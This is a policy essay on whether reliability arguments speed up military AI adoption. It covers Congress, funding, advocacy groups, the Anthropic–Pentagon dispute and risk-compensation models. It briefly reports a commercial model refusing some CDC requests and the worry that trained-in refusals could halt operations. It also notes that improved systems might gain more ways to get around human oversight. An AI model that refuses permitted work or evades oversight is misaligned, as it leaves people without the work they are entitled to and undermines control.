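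It is not publicly known whether agencies met the other deadlines. The lack of news is weaker evidence of a missed deadline here, because the testing methods and the assurance strategy go to White House officials for review before publication, so agencies could have delivered both on time without outsiders hearing of it. Until the policy on national security systems is published, outsiders cannot tell what has replaced Biden's minimum practices.

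### What Congress has added

A president can cancel conditions as easily as set them, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. In a letter to the congressional armed services committees, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) noted that Directive 3000.09 can change at any time without a vote, and asked Congress to put human oversight of lethal AI into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy.

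The NDAA for fiscal 2026 had already created two bodies, which ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes. Section 1533 creates a cross-Pentagon team to assess AI models, and section 1535 creates a committee of senior leaders to study where advanced AI is heading. The assessments are a condition of adoption only if a poor result keeps a model out of service. The committee is weaker still, because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. LawAI also warns that the committee's busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority.

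The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing weapons review into law and add criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect data on failures and near misses. Because these conditions would be set in law, a defence secretary could not repeal them by memo.

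The draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed the rules and accepted the cut, the office would have to certify more systems with much less money. Weapons would either wait longer for certification, which would confirm the commanders' complaints about testing, or be certified on less evidence.

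By late autumn, it was still unclear whether the rules would become law. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared a bill passed by the full House with one that had so far passed only the Senate committee. A week later, on 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

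Congress has also considered a lighter measure, listed in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It would require the defence secretary to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver of Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. The weapon could already be in use by then, but having to explain waivers may discourage careless ones.

### The money

Research agencies have funded work on AI assurance for years. In 2016, DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI because soldiers would need to understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019 to detect hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, develops ways to attack battlefield AI in order to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. All three programmes support assurance without requiring it, so a commander can field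 a system that none of them has examined.

Spending on assurance is hard to compare with spending on deployment because it is scattered across research, testing and weapons budgets. The few clear figures differ greatly. For fiscal 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For fiscal 2026, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for uncrewed aircraft.

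These figures don't give a fair ratio because the contract amounts are ceilings, drone budgets pay for airframes as well as software, and the institute's $10 million excludes spending by DARPA and the military's own testers. But the $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save by shrinking the test office is 30 times the institute's allocation. Even a generous increase for CAISI would not replace that money, and CAISI does not test weapons.

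The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request for fiscal 2027, for areas including munitions and drones. The list of areas does not include AI assurance, but it is not exhaustive. According to *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, nearly $69 billion of the increase was already in the administration's plans as one-time spending.

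### Tracing the argument's influence

The adoption argument appears in official documents, but it is harder to show that it changed a decision. The strongest evidence is the *AI Action Plan*, in which the White House gave unpredictability as its reason for the research. In its 2022 strategy, the Pentagon gave a similar reason for its work on Responsible AI. Officials thought the argument worth making in both documents, but they might have chosen the same programmes without it.

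It is unclear whether advocates persuaded officials. The plan's call to prioritise interpretability in the national research strategy closely matches the first recommendation in the FAS memo. But other groups, several of which the memo cites, were asking for similar things in 2025. DARPA had also been using the trust argument since 2016, five years before the commission's report, so advocates may have learned the wording from officials.

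The most demanding conditions arose for other reasons. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, mainly to prevent weapons from attacking unintended targets. Biden's bans on certain uses of AI protected civil liberties and human control over nuclear weapons. NSPM-11's rule against vendors switching systems off followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

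ARI makes the most direct claim of influence, saying it helped section 1533 survive negotiations between the House and Senate. The claim is plausible but self-reported, and the benefits ARI describes are lower risk and responsible use, not faster fielding. On the House draft for fiscal 2027, ARI asked for quicker adoption and stronger safeguards as separate requests, and did not argue there that safeguards would speed adoption.

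The Senate committee also combined the two aims. It wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI while keeping humans responsible for them. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The adoption argument may have made that agreement easier, but the war with Iran is at least as good an explanation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a Hudson Institute analyst linked the proposed controls to the Pentagon's heavy use of AI in planning strikes there. On that account, Congress was responding to the military's existing use of AI rather than to a fear of fielding it.

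## What is known about persuading officials

Officials who repeat the adoption argument may have believed it before any advocate made it to them. Reports from meetings where advocates make their case are better evidence of whether officials change their minds, but almost all come from the advocates themselves.

### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) recounts the company's meetings with members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers, most of them Republicans, in the months before the 2024 presidential election. AE Studio's staff explained that nobody fully understands what happens inside a model, and that models improve in a regular way as developers add data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. They also described security weaknesses at AI companies and Chinese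 theft of intellectual property.

The company reports that listeners regularly came to see the issue as a big deal and then began to propose remedies themselves. Some suggested more money for the AI Safety Institute, and others wanted the Pentagon to prepare for AI that matches human abilities. Lawmakers were also receptive to a public-private research effort on AI safety as large as the Manhattan Project.

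AE Studio credits this progress to the competitive case for alignment, the speed of AI development, and its own credibility as a "conservative-leaning" voice. Any of these could have been the main cause. The company also advises helping officials to "feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) before proposing anything. If that order matters, the technical lesson may have caused officials' concern, and the competitive argument may only have made it easier for them to act on it.

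This is weak evidence. AE Studio was asking for government money for neglected alignment research, which it does itself. It admits in a footnote that it felt awkward about this at first and became more direct after people encouraged it to. Its audience had agreed to meet, and congressional staff have reasons to be polite to visitors. AE Studio doesn't report how many people it met, how many were unmoved, or whether anyone later voted or spent differently. There was no comparison group, and people in Washington were hearing more about AI from many sources in 2024.

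Even if the account is entirely accurate, it concerns support for alignment research. It describes no reaction from a commander or agency head who had held back an AI system and then decided to pay for assurance.

A few months later, AE Studio itself credited Washington's new interest in advanced AI mostly to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. Jake Sullivan, who has received such briefings, also thinks that events matter most. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that demonstrations of AI had definitely made an impression on him as national security adviser, but he thought that Congress generally reacts only to effects in the real world. These might be a catastrophe like the attacks of 11 September 2001, or an accumulation of smaller shocks, such as job losses and a rival's announcement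 of a new military capability.

Sullivan preferred concrete risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to questions about human extinction, which he called "too imponderable at the moment". He said he still took those questions seriously, and he had widely circulated a well-known scenario of runaway AI progress and asked technologists how credible it was. An official like him is probably easier to persuade with an argument about reliability than with a prediction of extinction.

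Sullivan's explanation for slow adoption had changed, though. When the interviewer asked why the White House apparently still had nothing like ChatGPT, he blamed the government's slow culture and legal problems, especially on classified systems. He didn't mention doubts about reliability, although nine months earlier he had told the officers that "uncertainty breeds caution". The question was a natural place to repeat that argument, though leaving it out of one answer in a long interview doesn't amount to retracting it.

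### One essay for two audiences

AE Studio published two versions of its 2025 essay. The one on a forum popular with alignment researchers compared alignment to renewable energy, while the one on AE Studio's own site compared it to the F-16. Both cite the same ten research papers and share most of their sentences.

| | Renewable energy version | F-16 version |
|---|---|---|
| Example of falling costs | Solar panels, from $100 a watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts |
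| How it refers to conservatives | As "them" | As "us conservatives" |
| Whether current methods would align superintelligent AI | Very unlikely to be enough | Not discussed |
| Whether a global pause on AI could become plausible | Possibly, in time | Not discussed |

Changing the analogy to suit the reader seems harmless, because neither analogy is evidence about AI. A Republican staff member who dislikes subsidies for solar power might stop reading at the solar analogy but welcome one about the F-16 fighter aircraft.

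The missing caveats are more serious. Forum readers learned that methods like those in the ten papers would probably not control superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and that improving current systems could give those systems more ways to get around human oversight. Officials who read only the F-16 version learned neither, and they are the people AE Studio wants to set budgets. They might reasonably conclude that a modest programme of useful research would solve the problem. The F-16 version mentions existential threats and the real risks of advanced AI, but it leaves out why the research it recommends might fall short.

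Both versions are public, and an aide who found the second might wonder what else the company tells other audiences. Tailoring also depends on the right messenger. AE Studio warns against sending people who only pretend to be conservative, but there are few real conservatives to send. Fewer than 2% of respondents called themselves conservative in its survey of alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk.

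Officials who support safety work because it promises an advantage may stop supporting it if the advantage disappears. AE Studio expected the incoming Republican government to refuse any alignment measure with significant drawbacks. If AE Studio was right, officials persuaded by the competitive case might fund safety work that improves products, but they would have no reason to accept a safeguard that made a model slower or less useful.

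### Telling officials that AI may cause extinction

Some campaigners tell officials that AI could kill everyone, rather than making the competitive case. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, has done this on the largest scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the first months of the group's work in Britain. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties, usually with a colleague. A little over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

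ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, the number of lawmakers briefed had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. On its page about Britain, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and has more than 100 supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. If every supporter was briefed before signing up, about two-thirds of those briefed signed up, which is a high rate for such an alarming message. But some may have signed up without a briefing, and other parliamentarians may have refused to meet.

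By 5 May 2026 the number of signatories had reached 125, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation written for potential donors. ControlAI had also prompted two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill. The evaluation compares how quickly ControlAI recruited parliamentarians with the rates of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concludes that ControlAI's outreach is probably among the most cost-effective uses of money for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. The comparison can't show whether the same staff would have recruited more parliamentarians with a different message.

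The recruits have not yet changed the law. ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligent AI, which Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, introduced as a private member's bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than moving money between budgets, and most of the British signatories have no authority over what the armed forces buy.

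ControlAI and AE Studio differ more in what they promise officials than in the language they use. The British statement calls superintelligence both an extinction risk and a national and global security threat. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading ControlAI's push for that recognition. Security language evidently works as well for a ban as for faster adoption. Unlike AE Studio, ControlAI doesn't tell officials that safety will help them win a race. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group moved from raising awareness to arguing for a prohibition as its supporters learned more.

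Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants superintelligence stopped, argues that speaking plainly about AI danger works better than many people think. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He reasons that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If the speaker sounds ashamed of the idea that AI could kill everyone, listeners learn to find it shameful too, but they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious, serious threat.

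If Soares is right, an advocate who fears extinction but talks only about dependable drones risks weakening their case, because officials may notice that they are holding something back. His evidence comes from his own conversations, though, and people who agree to talk to him about AI are an unusual group. One reader granted that confidence is useful but objected that speakers shouldn't act as if a belief is obvious when the audience doesn't find it so.

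In September 2025, a psychology professor directly warned a conservative audience about superintelligent AI at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He called for a worldwide end to developing it and rejected the idea of a race with China, saying both countries would be racing off the same cliff. He spent only a small part of the talk on extinction because he had found many people oddly unconcerned by it. Most of the talk was about the damage he said superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion, and he compared AI systems in data centres to immigrants who would never assimilate.

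He judged the talk a success because the audience asked good questions and conservative media followed up. This evidence is about as weak as AE Studio's and has the same problem of a friendly messenger. The talk does show that a speaker can tailor the reasons to an audience while keeping an unwelcome conclusion. AE Studio's F-16 version also left out the least welcome facts.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

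In late 2025 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, warned the department about AI reliability while a large contract was at stake. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Its terms for defence work had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While they were discussing GenAI.mil that autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

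Anthropic had different reasons for its two restrictions. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. In January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law, and a more capable model would strengthen that objection.

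Amodei and Pete Hegseth met on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's head of policy later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree.

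Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to deal with sabotage by adversaries. Even then, on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "we are very close here".

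Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

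The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, but it had not yet decided.

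Both sides therefore framed their concerns as reliability, but Anthropic worried that a model might kill the wrong person, while the Pentagon and the appeals court worried that it might refuse to work. The second worry has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. But the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, alter the model or shut it down. A refusal trained into a model could stop it in the middle of an operation, but a contract clause could do so only if the company had a technical means of enforcing it.

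The deeper disagreement was about who decides. If tests had shown Claude choosing the wrong target in one out of 20 autonomous attacks, Hegseth could have accepted the result, kept Claude out of such weapons, and still rejected the clause, because he objected to a company having the final say. If Claude had passed every test, Anthropic would have lost its stated reason for the weapons restriction but not its main reason for the other restriction. Reliability was also never Anthropic's only concern, since it had told the court that dropping limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values".

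The America First Policy Institute made the point about authority in its brief to the appeals court, the only one from an outside group in support of the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the brief, which argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold its technology or set conditions on its use creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael's main example was a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under attack would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, even if the company's judgement were sound.

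The case is therefore poor evidence that officials don't care about reliability. Demanding the right to every lawful use of Claude is different from planning to put it in charge of a weapon, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before operational use. The case does show that an official can find a warning about reliability reasonable and still refuse the condition that comes with it. It is much harder to persuade officials to give up some control, as Anthropic asked, than to pay for research that remains under their control, as AE Studio asks.

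The dispute may also affect what suppliers say about their products. Anthropic named a limit of its product, insisted on it and lost its military business, while the Pentagon turned to vendors that had not raised the concern. Nguyen and Horowitz explain that in June, NSPM-11 directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Companies can still report a weakness and leave the decision to the government. But sales staff may see little benefit in finding out when reporting a weakness would count as limiting use, and assurance depends on developers telling buyers where their systems fail.

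Nguyen thinks the memorandum settled who controls a deployed system, in the government's favour, but left open who decides which uses are lawful. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The government seems to have felt some of that loss. In April, while the appeals court was letting the designation stand, White House officials were discussing Mythos, Anthropic's new model for defensive cybersecurity, with Amodei, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was beginning to use it. Officials apparently resumed talks because the model was exceptionally useful, after the argument about reliability had failed to keep them going.

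### A study that would settle the question

The experiments described earlier give only hints about persuasion. The officers in Lushenko's research were indifferent to whether China had adopted a technology, which is a bad sign for the competitive half of the adoption argument. But the experiments measured trust in a system, and an official could decide to pay for better tests without trusting the system any more than before. Researchers would need to measure spending decisions as well.

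A better study would randomly assign officials to different briefings. Congressional staff, Pentagon programme managers and students at the war colleges could each hear one of four talks of the same length:

- the adoption argument;
- a warning that AI may cause human extinction;
- a plain explanation of how AI works, with no argument attached;
- a talk on an unrelated defence subject.

The plain explanation is included because AE Studio's own account suggests that it may produce most of the persuasive effect. Every speaker would give all four talks, so that a charming speaker could not make one message look better than the others. Researchers could also vary whether the speaker is introduced as a conservative, to measure the effect of a friendly messenger.

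Afterwards, each official would divide $100 million between fielding AI, testing it and researching alignment, and would decide whether to field a particular system whose tests were incomplete. The second choice matters because the adoption argument could backfire. Talk of competition with China may make delay seem harmful enough, in terms of the earlier model, to justify fielding an untested system. The briefing might then lead officials to spend more on assurance but make them less willing to wait for the results.

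Such a study would need about 1,000 people, or 250 per briefing, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two of the briefings. This assumes that the share of the money officials give to testing and alignment has a standard deviation of 20 points. Congress alone, with 535 offices, is too small to compare all four briefings. If 30% of the offices would support an amendment to fund AI testing anyway, and researchers split the offices into four equal groups, a briefing would have to raise support to about 46% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

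People find it easy to be generous with imaginary money, so the researchers should check months later what the participants actually did, such as which budget requests they made and whether they held a system back for testing.

An advocacy group planning to visit 90 congressional offices could start by visiting 45 chosen at random, then compare what the two halves did before visiting the rest. A test of this size would detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in support from 30% to nearly 60%, but several groups could pool their results to find smaller ones. The test would cost little more than the visits they already make, though they would have to accept that the results might embarrass them.

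## How more reliable AI can increase total risk

Suppose the advocates' briefings work, officials pay for assurance, and an AI program becomes ten times more reliable. It may still do more damage than before, because people will use it more. The number of failures to expect is

expected failures = uses × failures per use.

If the program fails once in 1,000 uses and analysts use it 10,000 times a year, they can expect 10 failures. Suppose engineers then cut the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, more units trust the program, and use rises to 200,000 a year. The expected number of failures rises to 20, because use grew 20-fold while the failure rate fell only 10-fold. The total rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Use of GenAI.mil grew on that scale, though probably not because its models had become more reliable.

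Officials may also check a more reliable program less carefully and give it higher-stakes tasks. If analysts used to catch half of 10 failures but now catch only a tenth of 20, uncaught failures rise from 5 to 18. If commanders also move the program from sorting photographs to recommending targets, each of those 18 could do far more harm.

Extra failures can be worth accepting, because people would have done some of the additional 190,000 tasks themselves and made their own mistakes. If they had done all of them and got 1 in 5,000 wrong, they would have made 38 mistakes, compared with the program's 19. But this argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, where a single failure may be too many. If each use has a one in a million chance of starting a disaster, 10,000 uses carry a risk of about 1%. If the chance per use falls to one in ten million but the number of uses rises to 200,000, the risk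 is about 2%.

The adoption argument is especially vulnerable to this objection because the benefit it promises is more use. If doubts about reliability are what keep militaries and agencies from using AI, removing those doubts could lead to a large, sudden increase in use.

### Racing to be first

A rival gives officials another reason to respond to a safety gain by moving faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out a simple model of this, and much later work on AI races builds on it.

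In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

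Take two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) with µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either team is. A team that lowers its safety level s by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and each extra win is worth s to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point less safe, which loses it half a point. Each team therefore gains by cutting precautions as long as s is above one half, so both settle at s = 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster.

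In general, the chance of disaster in this version is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. It is 80% with five bitter rivals and zero with two rivals who have half as much enmity. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than taking risks. Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals know their own capabilities, or each other's as well.

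The model describes a race with one decisive winner, which fits a contest for superintelligent AI better than it fits the purchase of a logistics tool. The model also leaves out safety research, which supporters of the adoption argument want governments to fund.

### When safety research backfires

In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe included safety research in a model of competition. According to Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned the model into a web tool, it represents companies competing to build a risky technology. Each company chooses a balance of safety and performance, where more of one means less of the other. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system and a bigger reward if no disaster happens.

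A safety breakthrough lets companies build an equally capable system more safely, or a more capable one at the same risk. Competition pushes them towards more capability, and this effect, known as risk compensation, can cancel the entire gain in safety. Risk does fall at a company that has already pushed performance as far as is practical, because it can't use the breakthrough to push further. Safety research therefore helps most when companies are careless. If they are already fairly careful, a small improvement may only lead them to take more risks, and only a large one is sure to make everyone safer.

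Suppose researchers give both teams in the race between two bitter rivals a method that removes a fifth of the danger at every level of precaution. The chance of disaster becomes 0.8 × (1 − s). If the teams kept their precautions at 0.5, it would fall from 50% to 40%. But each point of precaution now adds only 0.8 of a point of safety, so a team loses less safety by cutting precautions. Both teams keep cutting until s is 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

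| Danger the research removes | Precautions each team takes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A fifth | 25% | 60% |
| A third | None | 67% |
| Half | None | 50% |
| Nine-tenths | None | 10% |

Once the teams take no precautions, they have none left to cut, so better research makes the race safer. But the research has to remove more than half of the danger before the race is safer than it was with no research.

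Less hostile rivals start out more cautious, so they can cut back further on precautions. If the enmity is halved, both teams take full precautions at first and the chance of disaster is zero. Introducing the method that removes a fifth of the danger then raises that chance to 20%.

These extreme results depend on the winner taking everything and on the research working equally well for careful and careless teams. Modeling Cooperation says that a net rise in risk is plausible in its model but "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires restrictive assumptions. Risk compensation can more easily cancel some or all of the benefit than reverse it.

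A quite different model produces the same reversal. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes two states, one ahead of the other, whose knowledge of a technology grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. In one example with fairly low enmity, if each use of the most capable version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold back, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If the chance per use falls to 16%, both states deploy that version at once, and the race ends in disaster about 17% of the time.

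Their example is autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that these weapons are safe enough, even though substantial risks remain. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a result until it greatly reduces the danger. But where states are hostile enough to use their most dangerous weapons anyway, making those weapons safer reduces the total risk.

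Some research makes careful work faster, rather than making careless work safer as the method in the table does. If precautions slowed the two bitter rivals half as much as before, each would take full precautions and the chance of disaster would fall to zero. A negative alignment tax, which AE Studio hopes for, would have the same effect, since no team would gain by skipping a precaution that made it faster. Advocates who want to answer the charge of acceleration therefore need research that reduces how much precautions slow teams down. Much of what they propose could do this, but it could also make careless work safer.

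### Drivers, taxis and anti-lock brakes

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road traffic. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules from the 1960s that required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety equipment in cars. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the research, reports that Peltzman projected earlier accident rates forward and compared them with what happened. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths. He argued that drivers had responded to the extra protection by taking more risks, which shifted some of the deaths from drivers to pedestrians.

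Later researchers mostly found smaller effects. Robert Crandall and John Graham, using data up to 1981, found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. William Evans and Graham studied laws on wearing seat belts in 50 states and estimated that the laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about risk compensation in HIV prevention, goes further, saying later work proved Peltzman's results wrong.

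The Munich taxi study is harder to dismiss, because the researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that they collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and later recorded how the drivers behaved. Vrolix writes that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. In another year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

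Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering followed 1,307 ordinary drivers in Washington State for five years. They also found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. But according to Purdue News' *Study* (2006), only 16 of the drivers' 614 accidents caused an injury, so the researchers could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in injuries.

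Outside traffic, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on existential risk, also concludes that riskier behavior usually offsets only part of a safety improvement. People take time to notice that something has become safer, and they often have little to gain by being more reckless. For example, a pilot who ignored every safety rule might save the passengers only a few minutes.

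According to the essay, the offset is probably larger where fear of an accident stops people from doing much of what they want to do. If aeroplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Racing drivers also seem to offset much of the benefit of safer cars by driving faster, since a little extra speed can win a race. Some military uses of AI resemble both cases. Making autonomous weapons safer may release a great deal of unused potential, and their buyers are competing, whereas making office tools safer would release little.

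James Hedlund, whose work Vrolix summarises, proposed judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure by asking whether they notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to do so. Assurance for military AI invites compensation on the first three counts, because it is meant to change the minds of people who want to use the system. A government can mainly influence the fourth, by limiting what commanders may do with a system they have come to trust.

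### Faster use and faster development

So far, acceleration has meant that armed forces use more of the AI they can already buy. The adoption argument might also speed up the development of stronger models if defence work gives developers money, data or political support. People who worry about losing control of AI usually fear faster development more than wider military use, because testers can at least examine the abilities of a model that already exists.

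The direct payments look too small to speed up AI development much. The Pentagon's four contracts with frontier developers in July 2025 were worth a total of at most $800 million. Paul Christiano estimated that an extra $10 billion of investment in 2023 would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. At that rate, the contracts would bring it forward by about half a day to a day, or by less than a week even if defence money were five times as effective as other investment. The effect would probably be smaller now because total AI investment has grown.

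Anthropic's court filings contain much larger numbers. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He also warned that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that rely on the Pentagon's approval, according to domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*.

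These figures measure the damage a blacklisting could do, not the value of defence orders. Fortune (2026) reported that the designation required contractors to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work, but Rao also allowed for customers who might interpret the designation more broadly and drop Claude altogether. A company asking a court for help also has reason to stress its losses. The filings suggest that a frontier developer needs the government's goodwill more than its orders. They don't show how much defence demand speeds up research, and there seems to be no public estimate of that. Losing its Pentagon business evidently did not stop Anthropic from building models that officials wanted, such as Mythos.

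Defence work may not provide much training data either. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, so it could hardly have learned from that use. Other contracts may allow more access, but secrecy will often prevent it.

Political support is harder to measure and may matter most. An official whose agency depends on a model has a reason to help its maker get electricity and chips, and to oppose rules that might slow the company down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Advocates of reliable AI who promise an advantage over China repeat the premise of that reasoning, even if they draw a safer conclusion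 from it.

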